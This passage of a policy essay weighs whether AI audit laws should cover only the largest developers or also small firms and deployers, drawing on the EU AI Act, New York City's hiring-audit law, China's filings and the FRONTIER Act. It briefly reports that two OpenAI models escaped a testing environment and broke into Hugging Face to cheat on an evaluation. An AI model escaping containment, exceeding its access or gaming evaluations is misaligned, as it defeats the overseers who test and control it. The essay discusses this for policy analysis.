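| AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, which may be a notified body | August 2, 2028 |

So any company that sells software for rejecting job applicants, whether a start-up or a multinational, can certify its own product. Biometrics is the only field on the Act's list where an outside assessor, called a notified body, may be compulsory. If the official standards aren't ready in time, providers of biometric systems will have to use one. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other fields, but it must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies.

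The 2026 amendments confirm that a manufacturer that adds a high-risk AI component to a regulated product doesn't have to hire an outside assessor if the product's own law offers another route. That route is usually to follow official standards, and the manufacturer must then also follow standards covering the AI requirements. For some of the largest companies, the EU's AI Office is generally responsible for any outside assessment a high-risk system needs. This applies if the system's provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform. Notified bodies would carry out the assessment on the Commission's behalf.

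For a biometric system, a notified body examines the technical documentation and the provider's quality management system to see whether the product is fit for its stated purpose. Unlike a safety audit of a frontier developer, this assessment does not cover whether the general-purpose model inside could help someone build a weapon. The provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If the system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not require a new assessment.

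Deployers are even less exposed to outside assessment. A hospital or employer that uses a high-risk system has its own duties, and some deployers must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, but they do this themselves. The amendments let them reuse parts of a data protection assessment and direct the AI Office to supply a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool to fill it in.

### What the 2026 amendments changed for small firms

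The original start dates were August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official version of the amending law, attributes the heavier-than-expected compliance burden partly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national assessment systems.

The delay could let some systems avoid the rules indefinitely, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company that releases a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged without ever doing a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

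The amendments also extend several forms of relief from small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) to "small mid-caps", which are companies too large to be SMEs but with fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in turnover, according to ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026). Both groups can use a simplified form for technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept, and can keep their quality management proportionate to their size. Fines for small mid-caps are now capped at the lower of the Act's two limits, a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover. The Commission estimated that the change would help another 8,250 companies.

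This relief does not remove the assessment. A small company selling biometric software without official standards still needs a notified body, and the amended law requires smaller providers to keep the rigour needed to comply. ACT, a trade group for small developers that lobbied for the changes, complains that the delay does not reduce the cost of compliance. It cites Commission estimates of hundreds of thousands of euros for a single high-risk product. ACT has an interest in the argument, but it is right that a later deadline does not make an assessment cheaper.

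### New York City's hiring audits

CSIS notes that the frontier laws in California and New York State apply only to model developers. New York City's earlier Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to obtain an independent audit, including small employers that have never trained a model.

An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion in New York City unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so no tool can fail the audit. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses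 the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents at 391 employers, much as an applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such tool. Others could decide that theirs was exempt, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide this themselves without having to tell anyone. The researchers called this "null compliance", since an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law. Employers also have a reason to decide that the law does not apply, because they could be sued for discrimination if an audit reveals a low ratio.

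The city did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Few applicants would know that software had rejected them, let alone that the software had not been audited.

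The law is fairly strong evidence that a duty on thousands of deployers can fail when nobody knows which of them it covers, but weaker evidence against auditing deployers at all. A city could give inspectors a list to start from by requiring every employer above some size to declare whether it uses such a tool.

### Colorado and China

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered deployers more broadly but did not require outside auditors. As first passed, it applied to systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers also had to write impact assessments. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could avoid some duties if they did not train the system on their own data, since changing a system makes a small firm more like a developer. Legislators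 reopened the Act in 2025 and postponed its start to June 30, 2026, so the 2024 text may not reflect deployers' present duties.

The federal FRONTIER Act could allow this kind of law. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill's July text would preserve state rules on how deployers and users use AI.

In China, coverage depends mainly on whether the public can use a service. Rules in force since August 2023 require providers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. Officials apply this to most public chatbots. A ten-person start-up that offers one therefore usually has to file, even though a huge company that uses a model only internally does not. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

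Firms that build on another company's model have an easier route. If their app only calls a model that has already gone through the process, they can usually register with a local office. The regulator counted 105 such registrations by the end of 2024. China therefore covers many more small firms than any American frontier law does, partly by requiring less of firms that don't modify the model.

But much of the assessment concerns content. Technical guidance from 2024 tells providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering risks such as political content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider can run the assessment itself or hire someone else, so the system combines official review with what may be a self-assessment. This shows that a government can process filings from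 hundreds of firms without a size threshold, but it is much weaker evidence that a government could check whether that many firms' models can help with weapons, or whether the firms can keep control of an advanced model.

### What voluntary certificates examine

A firm that isn't legally required to be assessed may still want a certificate, usually because a customer asks for one. The most widely recognised AI certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It covers AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI, and it suits deployers as well as developers. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are certified, as are much smaller companies such as Synthesia, which makes AI video software.

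To get certified, a firm decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover, identifies the risks and chooses controls to deal with them. The standard lists 38 controls, and the firm must justify any it leaves out. An outside certification body reviews the firm's documents, then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check every year.

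This work can be valuable because many failures at a deployer are organisational. Perhaps no one was responsible for checking the tool's output, or a complaint never reached anyone who could switch the tool off. A good management system should catch such problems, and it may be more useful to the hospital than a report on the laboratory's weapons tests.

An outsider can learn very little about dangerous capabilities from the certificate, though, because the auditor examines the process and not the model. The standard doesn't limit what a model may be able to do or require any particular test of its capabilities. Two developers could hold the same certificate even if one had thoroughly tested whether its model could help with biological weapons and the other had only briefly mentioned the subject in its risk register. The certificate may also cover only one product or division.

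AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, is closer to a product test. It covers AI agents, systems that can take actions such as issuing refunds or changing records. Its requirements concern security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability and effects on society. Testers try to make the agent misbehave, for example by leaking data or giving harmful advice, and repeat the tests during the certificate's one-year term. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was an early holder. The company behind AIUC-1 also arranges insurance for agents, so bad testing could eventually cost it money, but it has a commercial reason to certify many customers.

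The standard includes requirements on catastrophic misuse, but its tests cover the agent that customers use, with its filters and restrictions in place. The tests could show that a customer-service agent refuses to discuss nerve agents, but not what the underlying model would do if someone removed those restrictions, or whether its developer protects the weights from theft.

### Duties passed down by contract

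Contracts can bring outside scrutiny to firms that no audit law covers, and the EU's AI Act makes some of these contracts compulsory. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Under the 2026 amendments, companies that fail to meet this obligation can be fined.

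Suppliers of free, open-source tools don't have to sign such agreements unless the tool is a general-purpose model. This requirement seems hard to apply to open-weight models. The developer may never learn who has downloaded its model, and a small software company has little power to make a laboratory on another continent negotiate.

A related duty applies when a firm turns another firm's AI system into a high-risk one. The firm that made the change becomes the provider, and the original firm must share its documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow access for testing. The original firm can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious supplier might put that statement in every contract, and its customers would have to do without the help or find a different supplier.

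Private buyers can ask for more than the law requires. The hospital could require its software company to hold a certificate, report changes to the model and allow an outside test each year. The software company could try to get matching promises from the laboratory, but it is probably one of thousands of customers and would have to accept the standard terms. Contract requirements therefore tend not to reach the laboratory, which has most of the information about the original training.

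Governments are larger buyers and have more bargaining power. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to write an impact assessment, and agencies need their suppliers' help with both. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set their own procurement rules, so a state that buys AI for its public hospitals could demand an outside test from every supplier, including companies with 20 employees.

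## The case for auditing only the largest developers

Supporters of narrow coverage argue that the worst dangers from AI appear first in the most capable models, which only a few very rich firms can build. Serious audits are expensive and require scarce experts. An hour spent auditing one of those few firms should therefore prevent more harm than an hour spent auditing any other, and thousands of smaller firms can work without being audited.

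Investors and startup groups also want to exempt small firms from audits, but mainly to protect competition. Some would prefer not to regulate AI development at all. Politicians often make both arguments in the same speech, though the two lead to different conclusions about whether to audit some firms.

### Where the worst dangers appear

Some dangers arise before a model reaches any customer. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The models were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. Only OpenAI, or an auditor with access to its internal testing, could have checked beforehand whether the environment was secure.

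But dangerous capabilities may not stay with the leading laboratories for long. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), concedes that the risks will spread as other models, including open ones, approach today's frontier. If anyone can now download the equivalent of a model that only OpenAI could build last year, auditing OpenAI won't stop a criminal from using the free model to attack a hospital's computers.

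Supporters reply that an audit at the frontier gives everyone else a warning. Lehane uses a colleague's phrase, the "defenders window", for the limited period in which defenders can use frontier AI to strengthen critical systems before powerful means of attack become widespread. The longer that period lasts, the more useful the warning is. Hospitals might be able to replace their most vulnerable software in two years, but they could not do it in three months.

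Ball and Ramakrishnan, who make the fullest case for regulating the largest companies, accept that rules for companies at the frontier may not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They think such rules would still be necessary, because some risks, such as sophisticated deception that emerges during training, would remain distinctive to the most advanced systems. They admit they have no very good answer for the models behind the frontier. Strict limits on who may have a powerful model could threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation, so they favour massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure. Their argument for auditing the largest developers is a good one, but it doesn't show that the others are safe to leave out.

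### How many firms can build such models

In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote that five to ten American firms were at the frontier and that a frontier system cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz doubts that lawmakers can easily separate these firms from startups. Its investor Guido Appenzeller says in *What Counts as an AI Startup?* that a couple of PhD students can sometimes raise more than $100 million, enough to train a model that some people would call frontier.

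Appenzeller also calls any fixed compute threshold "a time bomb". By his figures, a leading AI chip went from about 4 trillion operations per second to 4 quadrillion in ten years. At the later speed, one chip would still need almost 800 years to reach the American laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. Another thousandfold improvement would cut this to less than ten months. Real training runs don't keep chips at full speed, so the threshold is further from failing than "time bomb" suggests, but he is right that it will eventually stop separating large firms from small ones.

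A spending test deals with most of this. It would exempt a hobbyist however fast the chips became, and $100 million is only a tenth of the yearly spending in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule. But it could miss dangerous models, because the cost of reaching any particular capability can fall even as the cost of leading the field rises. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after the leading firms have built more capable ones. Whether it is enough to audit a few firms therefore depends on the cost of building a dangerous model, which may be far below the cost of building the best one.

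Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must review the thresholds at least every two years and may raise them but not lower them. If cheaper models became dangerous, the Under Secretary would have to wait for Congress to pass a new law. Anthropic (2026) is more flexible in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for legislators. It suggests that an agency review the coverage criteria at least once a year, and accepts that a capability test may become necessary as dangerous models take less compute to train.

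### Why Ball and Ramakrishnan start with the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law should apply to companies because companies change more slowly than models or the ways people use them. A legislator without technical training can follow which firms lead the field and roughly what they spend, but would find it much harder to track which training method matters this year.

Rules for individual models have to define what counts as a new model, which is difficult because developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software. Requiring a disclosure for every small change would be unworkable, but a looser definition could miss a change that mattered. A company-based rule could avoid this problem by having a developer report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its systems, and report big decisions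 in between.

Models can also be dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer whose best model is a capable autonomous agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology, and whose weaker model has that knowledge but can do little with it. Tests of each model alone could miss what the two could do together. They could also miss what hundreds of small models could do when run in parallel, even if none is large enough to meet a compute threshold. And if a large model doing automated research discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a powerful model with little compute, a rule based on training compute might not cover the new model.

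Ball and Ramakrishnan object to regulating uses of AI because legislators can't foresee them. A general-purpose model may create kinds of scientific or commercial work that don't exist yet, and a rule written today would be based on the assumption that people should keep working as they do now. Such rules also make deployers answer technical questions that even AI researchers might struggle with. Companies may respond by leaving every decision about AI to senior management. Drawing on the work of Jeffrey Ding, they think this would slow the experimentation that makes a new technology useful.

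Some supporters of auditing only the largest developers compare AI developers with banks. American law regulates drugs mostly one product at a time, because what a drug's maker does after the drug leaves the factory seldom makes it riskier. A bank's products can suddenly become dangerous if the bank's processes fail, so the law regulates much of finance through the institution. A frontier developer resembles a bank because its models stay safe only while it keeps watching for new attacks and protecting its systems. The comparison works well for a closed model that runs on the developer's servers. An open-weight model is more like a drug, because the developer's later conduct has little effect on what the model does once people have downloaded it.

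Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest using a company's spending on AI research and development as the trigger, though the $1 billion a year in their sample rule is only an illustration. Legislators could choose another amount, count only spending on computing power, or combine the two kinds of spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan also accept a rule triggered by a single large model as a sensible intermediate step, provided its duties extend to the whole company. The American frontier laws, which combine compute and financial tests, are closer to that version than to a pure spending rule.

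A developer might try to avoid audits by dividing its research budget among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic. Banking regulators, for example, check whether companies are under common control. Evasion would also be easy to notice with so few firms at the frontier. That seems right if the rule is drafted carefully. But the FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate is flawed, and could let a directly owned laboratory avoid having its parent's money counted.

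None of this shows that the largest companies need an audit. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties, from publishing information, to using independent auditors for especially risky decisions, to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear power plants, but they endorse no particular set. The case for compulsory audits has to rest on other work, such as the finding by Brundage and colleagues that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

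### Where an auditor's time does most good

A serious audit is demanding partly because of the access it requires. Anthropic's framework would give evaluators the unredacted version of a developer's latest risk report, access to the developer's most capable models and a chance to question the company. An evaluator who handled a model with its safeguards removed would need strong security to keep thieves from stealing it. The FRONTIER Act would also require the organisations that judge the largest developers' safeguards to show that they are independent of the AI industry, which employs many of the people best qualified for this work. Anthropic acknowledges that there is not yet a mature supply of independent evaluators.

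Auditing only the largest developers could help keep auditors scarce. Few people will train for a profession with five clients, and an auditor with so few would find it hard to risk upsetting one. A law that covered a hundred firms would create steadier demand. Supporters of a narrow rule can answer that a hundred firms looking for auditors next year would mostly find bad ones, and that governments can increase the supply in other ways. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes federal grants for new assessment organisations, and Anthropic suggests government money or a common industry fund. Which side is right depends on how quickly people can learn to audit AI developers, and on how much auditing a small developer would need.

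Even with a fixed number of auditors, some of their time may be better spent outside the most dangerous firms. Suppose a large developer poses fifty times as much risk as a smaller laboratory. The first thousand hours of auditing should go to the large developer. But after ten thousand hours there, another few days may uncover less than the first few days at a laboratory that no outsider has examined. The best reply is that auditors achieve very little in their first few days at any company, because they are still arranging access and learning how it works. To choose between these arguments, a regulator would need to know how soon repeated audits of the same firm stop finding serious problems.

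An audit of a large developer may also protect many people beyond its own customers, since thousands of other firms build on its models. It protects them only if the auditor's findings still apply after those firms modify the models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praises the FRONTIER Act, warns that the frontier model might one day be the wrong thing to regulate, because controls on it would miss later customisation.

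### The startup argument

Compliance is hard for startups because much of its cost doesn't shrink with the company. Perault (2025) argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that a large company can put dozens of lawyers and engineers on a complicated law while a startup can't, so rules on development give incumbents another advantage. Appenzeller describes AI companies of seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with legal training. They may spend a good part of their investors' money on computing power, but would have to hire outsiders to write a single impact report. Perault is head of AI policy at a16z, which invests in such companies and so has a direct financial interest in the argument.

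Perault would instead have governments punish harmful uses of AI, mostly under existing laws. Fraud is illegal with or without AI, just as hitting someone is illegal with or without a hammer, and no special law governs hammer manufacturing. Prosecutors may need technical training to bring cases involving AI, and new laws should address risks for which there is evidence.

This works reasonably well for fraud, where there is a culprit to find and usually a loss that a court can measure. It is much less convincing for a catastrophe. Someone who used AI to kill thousands of people could never compensate the victims' families, and might not care about prison. If a model escaped its developer's control, as OpenAI's did, there might be no criminal user to prosecute. a16z also argues that powerful open models are already available from abroad, so rules on American developers would slow those developers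 down without stopping anyone malicious. That argument has some force against rules meant to prevent misuse, but very little against an audit of whether a laboratory can contain its own models. The firm's position is also less absolute than its slogans. Its own list of its more recent proposals for federal law includes protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks and a national standard for model transparency.

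The safety and startup arguments conflict most clearly over a small company with an enormous computing budget. Suppose twenty people with no revenue spend $2 billion training a frontier model. By the safety argument, they need an audit at least as much as a giant does, since they can build the same kind of model with fewer people to guard it, but the startup argument would exempt them as challengers to the largest firms. a16z prefers revenue to compute or training cost as a threshold, because revenue shows that a product has reached the market and that the company can probably afford legal help. It worries that even California's $500 million threshold is too low, since one company with few employees reached that annual rate of sales in about 15 months.

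Exempt startups could still pay indirectly for audits of large developers. Engine, an organisation that speaks for startups, points out that most of them build on other companies' models. Engine warns in *AI policy impacts startup competitiveness* that audit requirements on large developers could make those models more expensive or harder to get. The price increase depends on the cost of the audit relative to the developer's budget. If a developer spent $10 billion on AI over three years, audits at $10 million a year would add 0.3% to that spending. Delays to new models could matter more than the audit fees.

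Some critics suspect that large companies ask for regulation to burden their rivals. In August 2026, when OpenAI urged California to strengthen its AI safety law, Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that expensive new requirements could become a "moat" around established firms. He added that the protections might be needed anyway. A threshold that exempts smaller developers removes much of this problem, though a company near the threshold would still have to plan for the cost of crossing it.

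### What the bill's sponsors, OpenAI and Anthropic want

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors use both arguments. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) includes statements from six of them. Obernolte says the bill focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models to protect Americans from catastrophic risk. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, says it covers only a "handful of companies" and lets smaller innovators spend their time building technology. "Handful" describes the bill's top tier much better than the tier below, where yearly compliance audits would begin.

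OpenAI has moved a long way towards supporting compulsory audits. In 2025 it lobbied against California's law and told Governor Newsom, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Its June 2026 blueprint called for yearly compliance audits of large frontier developers. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised the blueprint for explaining how it would override state laws in much more detail than how it would define its thresholds. In September, Lehane wrote that federal safety requirements should apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, and not to startups or small developers. That month the company also backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement that an outside party judge whether safeguards are adequate, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, though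 it did not endorse the whole bill. OpenAI would have to undergo these audits, which makes its support more credible than if they burdened only other companies.

Anthropic's June framework would cover a developer that builds models using more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the American laws. Because either financial test is enough, the framework would cover the twenty-person laboratory with no revenue, which the FRONTIER Act's audit rules would not cover. PPC Land reported that an earlier Anthropic proposal, for transparency rules, suggested a revenue threshold of about $100 million. The company has therefore become more lenient towards firms with both modest sales and modest research budgets.

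In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), explains the draft's scope by citing the framework's coverage line. That line is the best available guide to whom the bill would cover, though the bill's final thresholds could differ.

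The draft would require outside evaluators to assess each covered developer and its models periodically. The evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The June framework had warned that companies might shop around for the most lenient evaluator, and had suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Shopping around matters more when a law covers only a few developers, because a single lenient evaluator could then assess a large share of the models it covers.

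## The case for covering smaller developers and deployers

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on very large models. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. But he also objected that the bill ignored whether people were using an AI system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, so it would have applied strict standards to a large system doing the most basic tasks.

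Critics of narrow coverage often combine complaints about dangerous capabilities with complaints about sensitive uses, but the two lead to different rules. A rule about dangerous capabilities would cover a start-up that gave away a model good at hacking, but not a hospital with a tool for drafting notes. A rule about sensitive uses would cover the hospital but not the start-up.

### Covering dangerous models of any size

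The working group that Newsom convened after the veto agreed that no single threshold would suffice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the group advised legislators to start with a law's aim. A law meant to protect start-ups could exempt firms with few employees or low revenue, while one meant to prevent the misuse of dangerous skills could sort firms by how their models perform on tests of those skills. The group also wanted regulators to be able to replace the metric as well as raise or lower the threshold.

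California's legislators took little of this advice. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the final version, the state's Department of Technology sends the legislature recommendations each year, but changing the definition requires a new law. The bill encourages but doesn't require frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their smaller models, and its reporting provisions don't cover firms whose models are all below the compute threshold. If the kind of small, dangerous model that Newsom worried about appears, state officials may first learn of it from news reports.

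The European Commission has more discretion. Under *Article 52* of the AI Act, which the Commission has published online, it can place an individual model in the systemic-risk tier even if the model took less than 10^25 operations to train. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's test results, reach, size and training data. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can also argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

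This power covers only general-purpose models, so a program that only designs proteins would probably fall outside it. The model must also have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and that standard rises as the best models improve. Suppose a small company releases a model in 2028 that can do what the most dangerous model of 2026 could. The new model would be just as dangerous, but unless the Commission relied on the model's impact, it would find it harder to call the model equivalent to the most advanced ones of 2028.

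An impact criterion can also cover models that aren't dangerous in Newsom's sense. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission, points out that some risks, such as those from bias, become important when a model is widely used, whatever its capabilities. A mediocre model that screens ten million loan applications could therefore belong in the tier.

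### How a capability trigger would work

A law could also attach duties to a test result. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose such a threshold for hacking. (This is Matthew Ball, not the co-author of Ball and Ramakrishnan.) They intend it as a common minimum that would require enhanced safeguards at every frontier company, not as a way to decide which firms a law covers. But a legislator could use it for that, because it doesn't refer to the developer's size.

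The test takes place on a simulated corporate network, where the model must carry out a 32-step attack from beginning to end, using no more than 100 million tokens per attempt. Everyone would use the same software to run the model, and the tester would have to set the number of attempts in advance. A model would cross the lowest threshold if its rate of complete attacks were distinguishable from zero.

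Anterola and colleagues chose zero because it is harder to dispute than a figure such as 5%. Zero also matches a change in what models could do, since no model released before 2026 completed the attack. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps but never finished in ten attempts. Two models released that April finished, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI had a cyber threshold in its own framework, judged that GPT-5.5 had reached it, and added safeguards. Anthropic had no such threshold, although it restricted Mythos to vetted partners, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. A common test would have put both companies under the same obligation.

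Anterola and colleagues try to stop a single lucky run from deciding the matter by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. This requirement needs more work, because with the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose, one success is enough to meet it. That may be acceptable, since a model that has completed the attack once has shown that it can. But the result then depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty.

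Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach in biology but found too little evidence to set any number. Most existing tests measure whether a model can supply information, while the later stages of making a weapon depend more on physical materials and laboratory skill. Programs that design proteins are another problem, because they could help someone modify a pathogen without being able to answer a question about it. A legislator who wanted a capability trigger for one of the most worrying kinds of specialised model would therefore not yet have a test to put in the law.

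### Testing a model to learn whether it needs testing

A capability trigger is circular, because someone must test a model to learn whether the law requires anyone to examine it. The test result also comes too late to trigger duties about how the model is trained. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that a developer that expects a bad result can avoid the duties by not testing.

The circularity is less serious if the first test is cheap. Ten attempts at the hacking test use at most a billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, they would cost up to $5,000, plus the cost of the simulated network and the people who run it. This is small compared with the cost of a full audit, and many start-ups could afford it. Testing every model would still make no sense. By early 2025 the platform Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models. Testing each at that price would cost $4.5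 billion, and most of that money would go on testing weak models.

Regulators therefore need some way to choose which models to test. A compute threshold of 10^26 operations would exclude the models that supporters of wider coverage want to include. A much lower threshold would work better if models above it only had to take a short test. Regulators could also use partial results to decide which models to retest. A model that completes 16 of the 32 steps is probably worth testing again after anyone improves it, and so are modified versions of any open-weight model that has passed.

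Another solution is to let regulators test a model on suspicion. The EU's 60-member scientific panel (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*) needs only a "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk or belongs in the systemic-risk tier to alert the AI Office (AI Act, copy on ai-act-law.eu). Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand access to general-purpose models for evaluation (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026), so it can run the test that the developer avoided. This works for any model that has attracted attention, but experts are unlikely to suspect a model that its developer has never released or described.

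Capability tests also don't measure how well a firm protects its model. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another study for the Commission, proposes a "dual-trigger" rule that would combine capability tests with safety tests, though the safety tests are still immature. In a rough calculation, Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year in expected harm from cybercrime, before counting any benefit to defenders. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would allow. These figures depend on the researchers' own guesses and could be far off, but they show how much the danger from one model can vary with who can use it.

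### Auditing AI where people use it

The argument for auditing deployers is that the same tool can be used safely at one organization and unsafely at another. Suppose two hospitals buy the same tool for drafting discharge notes. At one, a doctor compares every draft with the patient's record. At the other, busy doctors approve drafts without reading them, and the tool sometimes leaves out an allergy. An audit of the laboratory that trained the model could not detect this difference. An auditor at the second hospital could find the problem within days by comparing a hundred notes with the patients' records.

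Mondaq compares a general-purpose model to a jet engine and a system built for a sensitive task to an aircraft. A flaw in an engine can endanger every aircraft that uses it, but a sound engine doesn't guarantee a safe aircraft. By this analogy, audits of developers and audits of deployers check for different faults, and neither can replace the other.

Audits of deployers would do very little about the dangers that the frontier laws are meant to prevent. A criminal who downloads a model to attack a hospital's computers won't hire an auditor, and no deployer's auditor could have stopped a model from escaping during a laboratory's internal tests. The strongest candidates for these audits are organisations that make important decisions about people and that regulators can locate and fine.

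A rule based on how AI is used must also define which uses count, and firms have some control over whether theirs do. Under draft EU guidelines, a system is high-risk only if its intended purpose is on the Act's list, and the provider assesses that purpose before selling the system, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. Under the draft, involving a person in the decision does not remove a system from the high-risk category, though it can take a system outside New York City's hiring audit law. The guidelines would also treat several connected systems as one if together they influence a decision about someone, so a provider couldn't avoid the rules by splitting its product into parts that look harmless separately.

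### Covering firms that modify models

Some software companies adapt a laboratory's model before an organization such as a hospital uses it. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Williams, Schuett and Anderljung consider what the law should require of such firms. Their definition covers anyone who changes another developer's model, by fine-tuning it or adding software such as tools that let it act on its own. It excludes firms that use a model unchanged, so the paper does not make a case for auditing deployers.

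Their advice is cautious. Governments should begin with voluntary guidance and, when they regulate the original developers, require them to consider how others might modify their models. Where it is feasible, a developer could vet customers who want to fine-tune, watch for attempts to remove safeguards, or leave a safety margin in its own tests. Many of these measures are impractical for open-weight models, and even with a closed model nobody can predict every modification. Williams and colleagues therefore expect that some modifiers will eventually need duties of their own. They sketch a rule that asks up to three questions:

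1. Does the law already cover the original model? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Did the modifier knowingly make a significant change to the safeguards? If so, it is covered.
3. Does it have some other reason to think the change could have created an unacceptable risk? This could be a warning from the original developer, a large improvement in a dangerous field, or heavy use of compute.

A covered firm would register with the authorities and show either that its changes had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the risk. It could rely on the original developer's safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, if that argument still held after the changes. Williams and colleagues do not require an outside auditor for this, though a regulator could require one.

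The rule would treat the 20-person firm from the earlier example more sensibly than a compute test does. If the firm used 10^21 operations to teach a very large open-weight model medical vocabulary, it would normally have no duties. If it used the same trivial amount of computing to remove the model's refusals, it would have to register.

But a firm that weakens safeguards by accident is covered only if it has reason to suspect that it has done so, which gives it a motive not to check, as a capability trigger does. The first question also excludes any small model that the law doesn't already cover, however dangerous someone makes it. This exclusion keeps the rule manageable, but it leaves Newsom's objection unanswered. To cover a specialised model that a small laboratory built from scratch, legislators would still need a capability trigger or a power like the Commission's.

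### Would partial audits be worse than none?

If some small models are dangerous, Newsom's argument shows that auditing only large developers is incomplete, because it may miss those models. It doesn't show that those audits do more harm than good, so it isn't a reason to stop them.

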